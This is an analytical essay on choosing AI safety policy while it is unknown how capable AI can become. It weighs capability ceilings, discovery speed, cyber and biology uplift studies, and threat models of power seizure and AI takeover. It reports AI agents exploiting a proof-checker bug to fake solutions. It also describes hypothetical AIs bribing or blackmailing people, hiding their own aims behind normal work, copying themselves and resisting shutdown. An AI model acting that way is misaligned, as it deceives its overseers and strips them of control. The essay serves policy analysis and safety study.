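# Choosing an AI safety strategy without knowing how intelligent AI can become

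## Why safety strategy depends on how far AI can go

AI safety strategy is the choice of measures to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing large-scale harm. Laboratories make such choices when they decide which models to train and release, funders when they decide which research to pay for, and governments when they write laws or negotiate with other states. The measures range from routine testing of new models to a worldwide stop on building them. Which measures make sense depends partly on how capable AI can become, and nobody knows that. AI may level off near the ability of the best human experts, or it may go far beyond them. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go", according to AI News.

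A government might have to decide whether to prepare a halt to frontier training, the training of AI models more capable than any that exist now. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a design for such a halt, and some of them summarised it in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. States would stop production of chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones, and the older chips would gradually go out of service. The researchers think the halt could last a decade or more because the chip supply chain depends on a handful of firms. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

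If AI cannot get much beyond the best human experts, a halt to AI development would prevent only a fairly small further gain in capability, and many of the remaining dangers would be ones that regulators, police and security engineers already know something about. The halt would still disrupt a major industry and give some authority the power to decide which chips anyone may make. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet.

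If AI can outperform whole companies and ministries, nobody may be able to correct the mistake when such a system escapes control or its owner abuses it. A government that only then starts to design special chips and recruit inspectors has probably started too late, so preparing in advance for a halt to AI development looks like sensible insurance. If the truth lies somewhere in between, the value of preparing depends on what people would do with the extra years and whether they could get the same protection with less sacrifice.

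OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two schools of thought. If AI is a normal technology, conventional public policy should work. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, ordinary regulation will probably not do much, and governments will have to coordinate closely. This division mixes how capable AI becomes with how fast it spreads, but a planner needs to consider the two separately.

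### Ceiling, margin and deep uncertainty

A *ceiling* is a level of capability that AI cannot pass however hard developers try, whether because of physics, hardware, algorithms, data or the nature of the task. A limit that people impose is a policy rather than a ceiling. In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such a policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would cap how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the cap would be raised over time. The cap would constrain AI only if the ceiling lies above it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster, because the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose. He is right about the risk, but those choices do not change the ceiling.

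The *capability margin* is how far one AI system, or its owner, is ahead of everyone it might have to overcome. If capability is measured on a single scale, the margin can't exceed *C* − *R*, where *C* is the ceiling and *R* is the capability of the strongest opponent, which may be a state with its own AI. A low ceiling therefore keeps the margin small once the strongest opponent gets near it. A high ceiling allows a large margin, but the margin will stay small if opponents keep pace with the leader.

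*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or the value of the outcomes. People who disagree about how intelligent AI can become cannot agree on any of the three. Motor insurers do not face deep uncertainty, because they have long accident records, their actuaries share methods, and everyone measures loss in money.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a study largely from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judge it unlikely that AI will plateau at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect there to be relatively few real-world tasks in which AI far outperforms people, as it has in chess.

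They also reason from different models. Genewein and colleagues multiply the growth rates of hardware performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency. They find that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms, grows roughly tenfold each year. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from the history of electrification, in which nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a visible gain in productivity. Because one side is estimating growth in compute and the other how fast technology changes society, each could be right about its own quantity and still misjudge the other's.

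People disagree just as widely about values. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, while US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about that bill.

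A single best guess is a poor basis for planning under these conditions. Genewein and colleagues point out that when growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the growth rate compound, so the mean or median forecast may give a decision-maker very little information. They recommend working with several quantitative models at once and revising them often.

### Capability, speed and power

People often use "how smart AI gets" for three different quantities. Capability is what a system can do and how well. The amount of work done depends on how fast the system runs and how many copies there are. Power is the ability to change the world outside the computer, and it depends on what the system controls and who would resist it.

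An operator can easily speed up software by running it on better hardware, pause it, or copy it along with everything it has learned. Hypothetically, 100,000 copies of a system as skilled as a good engineer, each working at ten times human speed, would do a million engineer-years of work in a year, even though no single copy would be cleverer than a good engineer.

Falling costs matter most if the ceiling on AI capability is low, because costs can keep falling without a more capable frontier model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. They add that the fall would slow if developers spend much of the new computing power on research, or if useful work keeps demanding larger models, and that either may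 happen. Still, we should expect a great deal of change even if AI capabilities stop improving tomorrow.

A million copies of an AI working together might also solve problems that no single copy could, just as a large, well-run organisation solves problems that defeat each of its members. How much the extra copies help depends on the task. Many workers can divide up a search for software flaws, but adding analysts to a clinical trial doesn't make the patients respond any faster. A limit on how capable a single system can become is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

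An AI system's capability does not determine how much power it has. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, plays chess better than any human but controls nothing beyond the board. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the reverse, an AI agent that ran almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale by misbehaving, even if it were not exceptionally intelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument rests on this distinction. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and they describe a chain from capability to power to loss of control. In their view, those who fear superintelligence have given up on breaking the first link and try to give very powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would use audits, restricted access, fail-safes and other means to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power. They also doubt that AI will be meaningfully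 more capable than people with AI help. This claim is more about the margin than the ceiling, because people who use good tools raise *R* as the tools improve.

The claim is plausible as long as people still contribute something to their partnership with AI, or can at least trust the AI on their side. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a human paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most other areas. If more areas resemble chess than they expect, human overseers will depend on AI systems they cannot check.

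### Three working cases

In the **low case**, AI levels off near the best human experts, though it may run fast and in many copies. Within days, it could check all the software used by a country's hospitals and fix the flaws that a first-rate security engineer would find. It could not break into a network that the best human teams couldn't enter with unlimited time. The low case has to allow for exceptions, because AI passed the best humans at chess and Go years ago. Mathematics may be another exception. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that produced hundreds of manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. The low case describes most fields, and it becomes harder to defend as the exceptions multiply.

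In the **middle case**, AI is clearly better than the best humans in most fields, but the need for experiments, data and time still limits it, and organised humans can still oppose it. AI could propose drugs that no pharmaceutical company would have found, but it would need trials to establish which are safe. Nobody can simulate a human body precisely enough to replace those trials, and they run in real time. Such delays would also give a state that discovered a hostile AI operation time to cut off its electricity, money and access to laboratories.

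AI in the **high case** far exceeds large human organisations in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues set a similar bar for artificial superintelligence: a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. (They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 so that the experts cannot win by building a superintelligence first.) Even such a system could not send a signal faster than light, or predict a chaotic system from measurements too imprecise to determine the outcome. Known limits like these leave many practical questions open, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

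These working cases divide a continuum, and other planners could reasonably divide it elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues base their continuum on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. No computer can calculate it exactly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests for setting practical thresholds. Neither scale has a natural break at "best expert" or "large organisation".

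Real systems are also uneven across fields. The same AI might belong to the high case in mathematics, the middle case in biology and the low case in forecasting elections, where Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people have nearly reached the limit set by chance. The relevant ceiling for any particular danger is the one in the fields that danger involves.

### What the Asilomar principle leaves open

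The best-known advice on the subject comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Number 19 of its 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, "Capability Caution", is that since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

Experts agreed with the capability caution principle but drew different conclusions from it. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, a set of interviews for the institute, takes it to mean that planners should assume there are no upper limits until evidence shows otherwise. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told her that safety researchers should prepare for maximally capable AI, as cryptographers prepare for the worst attacker, and that "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." *The capability caution principle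 and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, a blog post, also recommends designing for the most awkward possibility instead of the most reassuring one. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted the principle but feared that it would distract from job losses and from terrorists who use AI. Guruduth Banavar of IBM also disliked assumed limits, but because he did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI can be.

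Read strictly, the principle excludes plans that work only if AI stops at expert level and plans that work only if AI has no limit, since both rely on strong assumptions about upper limits. It therefore excludes some plans that Conn supposes it allows, but it also excludes fewer plans overall than Conn supposes. Nearly every policy under discussion falls between these two extremes, and the principle gives no way to rank them.

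Yampolskiy's comparison with cryptography would justify preparing for the worst if doing so always required little sacrifice. A stronger cipher uses a little more computing time and does no harm if the attacker turns out to be unskilled. But if the ceiling on AI's intelligence is low, a ten-year halt to chip production would sacrifice a great deal for protection the world did not need, which is the outcome Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. To weigh that loss against the risk of preparing too little, a planner needs a decision rule, and Capability Caution does not provide one.

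A low ceiling on AI's intelligence would limit its benefits as well as its dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI levels off near the best experts, medicine would gain a vast supply of cheap expert labour. That would be valuable, but it may well not be enough to cure most major diseases that quickly.

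The government proposing a halt therefore has to consider lost and delayed benefits as well as dangers. In the low case, the halt forgoes little progress and prevents little harm, so the burden of imposing it matters a great deal. In the high case, it postpones the largest benefits, and people will die waiting for medicines that would have saved them. But those benefits could still arrive after the halt ends, whereas an irreversible catastrophe would eliminate them.

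A planner can first judge how high the ceiling on AI capability could be, then sort the dangers by how capable an AI must be to pose them. The next step is to choose a decision rule and decide how much weight to give an unlikely but very high ceiling. The planner can then decide where to put effort and test the main policies against each possible ceiling. Finally, the planner has to decide when to commit and when to wait for better evidence.

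## Judging how high the ceiling could be

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) lists six things that could stop AI progress. Some are limits that no technology could remove. Others are weaknesses in today's chips, algorithms or data, which might last a few years or much longer. A planner needs a rough idea of how high each limit is and how long it would last.

### Limits that could stop the rise

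Some limits apply to any intelligence. An ideal reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that started from a bad enough position, and it might meet systems or opponents it couldn't predict. Resources are another limit. Even with perfect hardware and algorithms, AI in our solar system could draw on only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and Ord notes that expansion to other stars would be slow.

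Genewein and colleagues add limits from physics, mathematics and logic. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, a finite space can hold only a limited amount of information, and no program can determine in every case whether another program will finish running. They also describe AIXI, a mathematical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power.

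The known theoretical limits rule out an all-knowing AI but leave the high case open, because a planner can infer little from them about practical ability. Even a very advanced computer could not search every possible game of chess, so AI will never play provably perfect chess. But chess programs use approximations, and they beat every human. Genewein and colleagues expect good approximations to exist for many other hard problems, and they suspect that often the only way to find out is to build one and run it.

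Lower ceilings could come from the technology developers use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may perform far worse than the best algorithm for the same amount of computing. Today's neural networks still make things up and struggle to keep learning after training. These faults have become less severe with each generation of models, but Genewein and colleagues cannot say whether that will continue. If it doesn't, the ceiling will last until somebody invents a better design. Nobody can predict when that will happen, so a ten-year plan may have to treat such a ceiling as real even though it isn't permanent.

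Developers may also run out of high-quality training text later this decade, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse. AlphaZero avoided this problem by searching for better moves than its first guesses and then learning from the results. That worked because the rules of chess determine who has won. Ord suspects that AI may level off in fields without such a clear test of success. A data shortage would then produce a low ceiling in management, for example, but barely affect mathematics.

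A deeper worry about data is the "abstraction barrier", an idea from Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind researchers. AI systems learn mostly from concepts that humans have already formed, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained on a vast library with no science from Newton onward would reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, AI might learn everything the best experts know and then struggle to go further.

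The last item on Ord's list is an early stall, in which the AI systems that begin the process are simply not good enough to carry it on. Genewein and colleagues describe several ways this could happen:

- Scaling could demand more money, chips and energy than the economy can supply.
- Research could get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. On the other hand, if AI can do the research, effective compute that grows tenfold a year would supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year.
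- Developers could lose the ability to tell whether a new system is better than the last. In one simulated mathematics conference, AI agents found a bug in the automatic proof checker, and many of them used it to "solve" problems they had not solved. Training on scores like these would make AI better at cheating.

They also count a deliberate slowdown as a possible brake, but that would be a policy rather than a ceiling.

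### How growth could level off

AI developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If better AI speeds up research and the research produces still better AI, growth could accelerate. Ord calls the time each round of this loop takes the *generation time*. He shows that capability could rise to infinity within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, if the first doubling of computer speed took two years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

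Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get anywhere near zero. Engineers need decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines and months to develop a better way of training a model. An AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds its model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. He therefore sketches an explosion in four phases:

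0. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
1. AI takes over more and more of the research, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs.
2. AI does all the research, the generation time reaches its minimum, and growth settles at a new, much faster exponential rate.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The last two phases follow the logistic equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

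Here *A* is capability, *k* is the growth rate when capability is still low, and *K* is the ceiling. The first term alone would give exponential growth, in which capability grows by the same percentage each year. The second term slows that growth, but only slightly at first. We can rewrite the right-hand side as *kA*(1 − *A*/*K*), so the second term removes 1% of the growth when capability is at 1% of the ceiling, half at half the ceiling, and all of it at the ceiling. The slowdown might represent a lack of remaining improvements. It might also represent the strain of managing ever larger and more complicated systems, in which case AI could level off well below the best possible design.

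Suppose two AI systems both start at a capability of 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1 million. After five years they would be at about 31 and 32, and hardly anyone could tell them apart. After ten years they would be at about 506 and 1,023. Ord warns more generally that measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

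The choice of scale can also mislead people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks AI can complete. Ord points out that this figure could go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the fairly routine computer work in METR's tests. The same AI might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from new examples, so a steep curve on one test is weak evidence of a high ceiling in general.

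AI could also reach a low ceiling abruptly. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year until the curve flattened.

### Why AI might pass human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes beyond human-level AI. Developers could continue to scale up computing power, models and data, or find a new kind of algorithm. Many AI systems could form a group that is more capable than any of its members. AI could also improve its successors by writing better code, producing better training data or dividing up the work more efficiently. Developers can follow all four routes at once, and progress on one may help with the others.

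The number of routes helps explain why Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will stall at exactly human level. For that to happen, several of the obstacles would have to become hard barriers at about the same point. Even if individual models stopped improving, operators could run more of them. They think, with what they call low confidence, that AI is more likely either to stall before human level or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence.

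By "human level" they mean the median person, whereas the low case puts the ceiling near the best experts, so their argument only partly applies to it. A plateau at the level of the median person would be a strange coincidence, because nothing about computers makes that level special. The level of the best experts is less arbitrary. Their work is the most advanced that humans have written down, so AI that learns mainly from human work might well slow down there.

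The argument about groups is a more serious challenge to the low case. Genewein and colleagues leave open what kinds of tasks a group does better than its members, and observe that today's AI groups gain mostly by working in parallel rather than specialising. If large groups turn out to be much better than their members at most tasks, a low ceiling on individual models would still lead to the middle case, or perhaps the high one.

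None of the three cases covers AI progress stalling before human level. For planning purposes, this outcome belongs with the low case, because AI would be cheap and plentiful, though people would have to do even more of the hard work.

### How much intelligence speeds up discovery

A very intelligent AI could still make discoveries slowly if it had to wait for experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to calculate how much faster a more intelligent agent would make discoveries. Luuk defines intelligence as skill in choosing which hypothesis to test, and assumes that every agent takes the same time to carry out a test.

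In the model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses, and a share *r* of them would lead to progress. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise it picks one at random, which works with probability *r*. Its overall chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)*r*. To compare a more intelligent agent, with β₁, to a less intelligent one, with β₂, we divide one chance by the other:

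*M* = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*]

Suppose β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.1 and *r* is 0.05, so one hypothesis in twenty is useful. The two chances are then 0.905 and 0.145, and the more intelligent agent makes progress about 6.2 times as fast. If every hypothesis is useful, *M* is 1, because even random picks succeed. As useful hypotheses become very rare, *M* approaches β₁/β₂, which is 9 in this example, so the advantage can't exceed ninefold however hard the problem gets.

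Luuk also ran 3,000 simulations. In each, an agent searched through 100 linked hypotheses, some of which it could test only after confirming others. Most versions also included hundreds of useless hypotheses. An agent with β = 0.9 finished 1.8 times as fast as one with β = 0.1 in the easiest version, and 8.9 times as fast in a version that represents research in the physical world.

The best possible agent, with β = 1, needed 9.4 time units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. Most of that gap comes from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. Dividing the totals by the time per test gives about nine tests in either setting. The simulation therefore shows how much slow tests would matter if intelligence could not shorten them, but not whether that condition is true.

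Luuk acknowledges that his model leaves out better instruments, which might make later tests much faster, but he replies that developing and validating each new instrument also takes time. The agents in the model run one test at a time and learn only whether a hypothesis passed or failed, whereas real researchers can run many experiments in parallel and learn about several hypotheses from each. The model also leaves out competition between agents and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers that even brilliant predictions need confirmation, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

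Someone who only needs a prediction good enough to act on has less need to confirm it, so the example doesn't fully answer Bostrom. The ninefold limit also depends on setting β = 0.1 for the ordinary agent, a figure Luuk chose and did not derive from human scientists. Against an agent with β = 0.0009, the same formula allows a thousandfold advantage.

His more general point about waiting for experiments is still persuasive, and it supports the middle case in biology and engineering, at least while tests there remain slow. It gives much weaker support in software, where Luuk agrees that tests can be fast. Waiting for experiments also limits only how fast AI improves, so AI could still eventually become very intelligent.

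### Forecasting and persuasion

Some tasks may offer little room for improvement, even to a far more intelligent system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

In 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that people also enter. The win is evidence against the view that the best human forecasters will stay ahead of AI. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that chance limits forecasting accuracy to just above the level of the best humans, because a winner can finish first by a small margin. If they are right, we should expect AI to win such tournaments often but never by much. Their prediction would fail if AI were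 clearly more accurate than good human teams, season after season.

The evidence on persuasion is harder for them to accommodate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Human experts were evidently not close to the limit in this task, so persuasion now looks like a poor example of a skill in which humans have little left to gain. But many people are glad to give to charity, and persuading them to donate is very different from persuading them to hand over a password or betray an employer, so the narrow prediction about acting against self-interest may still be right.

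### Chaos and the power to intervene

Forecasting has a firmer limit in chaotic systems, such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If a superintelligence measured the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately than we do, its error would take about ten doublings to reach the size of our initial error. It could therefore forecast about 20 days further ahead. Each additional 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement in accuracy, so even enormous gains in intelligence would extend forecasts only modestly.

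Narayanan and Kapoor could extend this argument to politics and markets, where people also react to one another's forecasts. If nobody can foresee how a society will respond, a superintelligence could not rely on a ten-year plan to control it.

But a system that can keep intervening doesn't need a ten-year forecast. A cyclist can't predict every gust and bump for the next hour, but stays upright by correcting each wobble before it grows. In the weather example, a controller that could measure and adjust the system every day would only need to predict one day ahead. An AI trying to get a candidate elected could try out messages, watch the polls and change course every morning, without knowing the result months in advance.

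This reply works only if the AI can see what is happening, act before errors become too large, and exert enough influence to make a difference. Other people will also be adjusting, some of them to stop it. The protection chaos offers therefore depends on the AI's power as well as its intelligence. Chaos strongly limits an AI that can only give advice, but it limits an AI with lasting control over money, machines or media much less.

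### Spreading belief over the three cases

Neither Ord nor Genewein and colleagues give probabilities for where AI will level off, and planners have no agreed estimates to use. Planners can still ask which beliefs would justify giving more weight to each case.

Anyone who puts most of the weight on the low case has to believe that training on human data will keep AI near the level of the best experts in most fields, and that running many copies will produce more work rather than new abilities. The abstraction barrier partly supports the first belief, but recent results in mathematics and persuasion count against it, at least in those fields. The second belief is still an open question, which researchers can already test by running large groups of AI agents.

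The middle case depends mostly on experiments being slow, and it has the most direct support in medicine, biology and manufacturing. Someone who expects simulations and better instruments to replace most of those experiments should shift probability from the middle case to the high one.

Support for the high case is more indirect. The known theoretical limits seem to lie far above anything a human organisation can do, and there are several independent ways to make AI more intelligent. Neither fact shows that developers will build AI that capable. The absence of a known barrier is not decisive either, because researchers often discover barriers only when they reach them. On the present evidence, it would be hard to defend giving negligible weight to any of the three cases.

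The weights should also depend on the length of the plan. Over five years, a shortage of data or a weakness in neural networks could hold AI back as much as a law of physics could. Over thirty years, researchers would have time to find a way around the first two, so a longer plan should give more weight to the high case. The weights should also differ by field. A planner worried about cyberattacks, where an AI can test an idea in seconds, has more reason to prepare for the high case than one worried about new weapons that take years to build and test.

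## Sorting the dangers by the capability they need

A ceiling on AI capability protects people only from dangers that require AI above that ceiling. A planner can therefore ask what minimum capability each route to catastrophe requires. People could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and a small group could use it to seize power. AI could also take over by itself, either as a huge number of human-level copies or as one system far superior to any human organisation.

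### Cyberattacks

An AI as skilled as a competent human hacker could carry out a serious cyberattack, because human hackers already do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to see how close AI is to that level. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

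AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier version had never completed that attack.

Real networks are often harder to attack than AISI's, which were small and had no one defending them. Mythos Preview also started with access and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could take over a well-defended system.

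Even so, many copies of an AI at this level could do a lot of damage. Suppose an attacker already had a foothold in 1,000 networks as weak as AISI's. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to attack them all. Copies of an AI that succeeds three times in ten could attack them all at once and take over about 300. A planner who assumes a low ceiling therefore still can't rule out mass break-ins, and a higher ceiling would add attacks that no human team could devise.

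### Biological attacks

An attacker who wants to reproduce a known virus needs expert knowledge, which AI could supply in the low case. The attacker also needs practical skill, materials and a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

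Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

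The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models also date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

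AI helped beginners far more with work they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information out of the models, despite the safeguards. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't compare their numbers directly. But together the studies suggest that beginners lack practical skill more than they lack information. If so, a beginner would gain less from a more intelligent AI than from a cheap laboratory robot. The trial provides little evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill.

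A new and worse pathogen would probably require more capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns of engineered pathogens that spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone they infect. As far as anyone knows, no human expert has made one. Designing such a pathogen may therefore require the AI described in the middle case, and the people making it would still have to wait for tests.

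### Seizure of power by a small group

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a dictator would no longer need their support if AI could do their jobs and obeyed every command. A group could also gain control of an automated army through a cyberattack or a hidden backdoor, or build its own.

To do these jobs, AI would only have to match ordinary soldiers and officials and have drones and robots to act through, so this danger exists even in the low case. It gets worse if developers learn to make AI perfectly obedient, because then no AI in the chain of command would refuse an unlawful order.

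Taking over the world is harder, because other states would have AI too. The group would need a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how a small economic lead could become very large if growth keeps speeding up. Suppose two economies both follow the curve exp(*t*²), where exp is the exponential function and *t* is time, but one of them is a single unit of time ahead. The ratio of their sizes is:

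exp((*t* + 1)²) / exp(*t*²) = exp(2*t* + 1)

The leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the other when *t* is 1, and about 150 times when *t* is 2. If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the ratio would never change. A low ceiling on AI could stop growth from speeding up before the lead became decisive. World conquest therefore depends on the ceiling much more than a coup in one country does.

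### Takeover by many human-level copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who has just trained a human-level AI could run a vast number of copies.

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is also enough to run 300 million copies for one year, so if training took a year, the same hardware could run about 300 million copies at once. If training took three months, the hardware must be four times as fast and could run about 1.2 billion.

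Three hundred million is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to rent hardware for more copies. Karnofsky bases his figures on rough estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but he assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. If each copy needed ten times as much and the training run stayed the same, there would be 30 million copies, still more than any company or army employs. He adds that using her central estimates throughout would make the number larger.

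The number of copies matters only if they work together. Karnofsky assumes they would because he wants to know whether AI could win, and he leaves why it would fight for later essays. Copies of one model might share the same faults, but they would work for different customers on different tasks. If most AIs stayed loyal to their owners, the hostile ones would face a huge number of equally capable opponents. Karnofsky is right that rival AIs would offer no such protection if they all sided against humans, but that requires assuming much more than a fault in one company's model.

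The copies would also depend on buildings, electricity and repairs, and people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. He expects the AIs to get around it by bribing or blackmailing people into renting servers for them, or by pretending to do their normal work while using a company's machines for their own ends. But in the low case, they would be no better at deception than the best human spies and fraudsters. Investigators do catch such people, and they would have AI to help them too.

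They might still act too late. Karnofsky compares a takeover to a revolution, which has warning signs but starts quickly once people see a chance to win together. Running fewer copies would not remove the danger either. If the world had plenty of spare computing power, a single escaped AI could break into servers, copy itself and earn money to rent more servers. The results from AISI's networks make the break-ins easier to believe.

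A low ceiling therefore doesn't rule out an AI takeover, but it would require large numbers of AIs to cooperate secretly, and it would be far easier if people had already put them in charge of servers, robots or weapons. Governments and companies can do something about both.

### Takeover by a far superior system

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the control of superintelligent AI for two decades. In MIRI's *The Problem*, it argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. The argument has five steps, which require different levels of capability:

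1. AI will not stop at human level. MIRI notes that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing a match against the strongest in about a year, and that transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. If this step is right, the low case is wrong, but AI could still level off in the middle case.
2. Superintelligent AI will pursue goals persistently. Long projects keep running into obstacles, and only a system that keeps working around them can finish. The same reasoning applies to any AI that can manage a long project, including in the low case.
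3. Its goals will be the wrong ones. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, but it doesn't let developers choose the goals behind that behaviour or check what they are. This could happen in any case. It gets worse in the middle case, where AI does work that its human trainers can't judge.
4. AI with the wrong goals will destroy humanity. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, so the motive doesn't require great intelligence. The ability to defeat everyone does, and here MIRI needs the high case.
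5. Governments can prevent this by halting progress towards superintelligence. A worldwide ban makes most sense if the fourth step is right. MIRI also recommends an "off switch", a system for shutting down dangerous AI projects quickly, which could help with smaller accidents wherever the ceiling lies.

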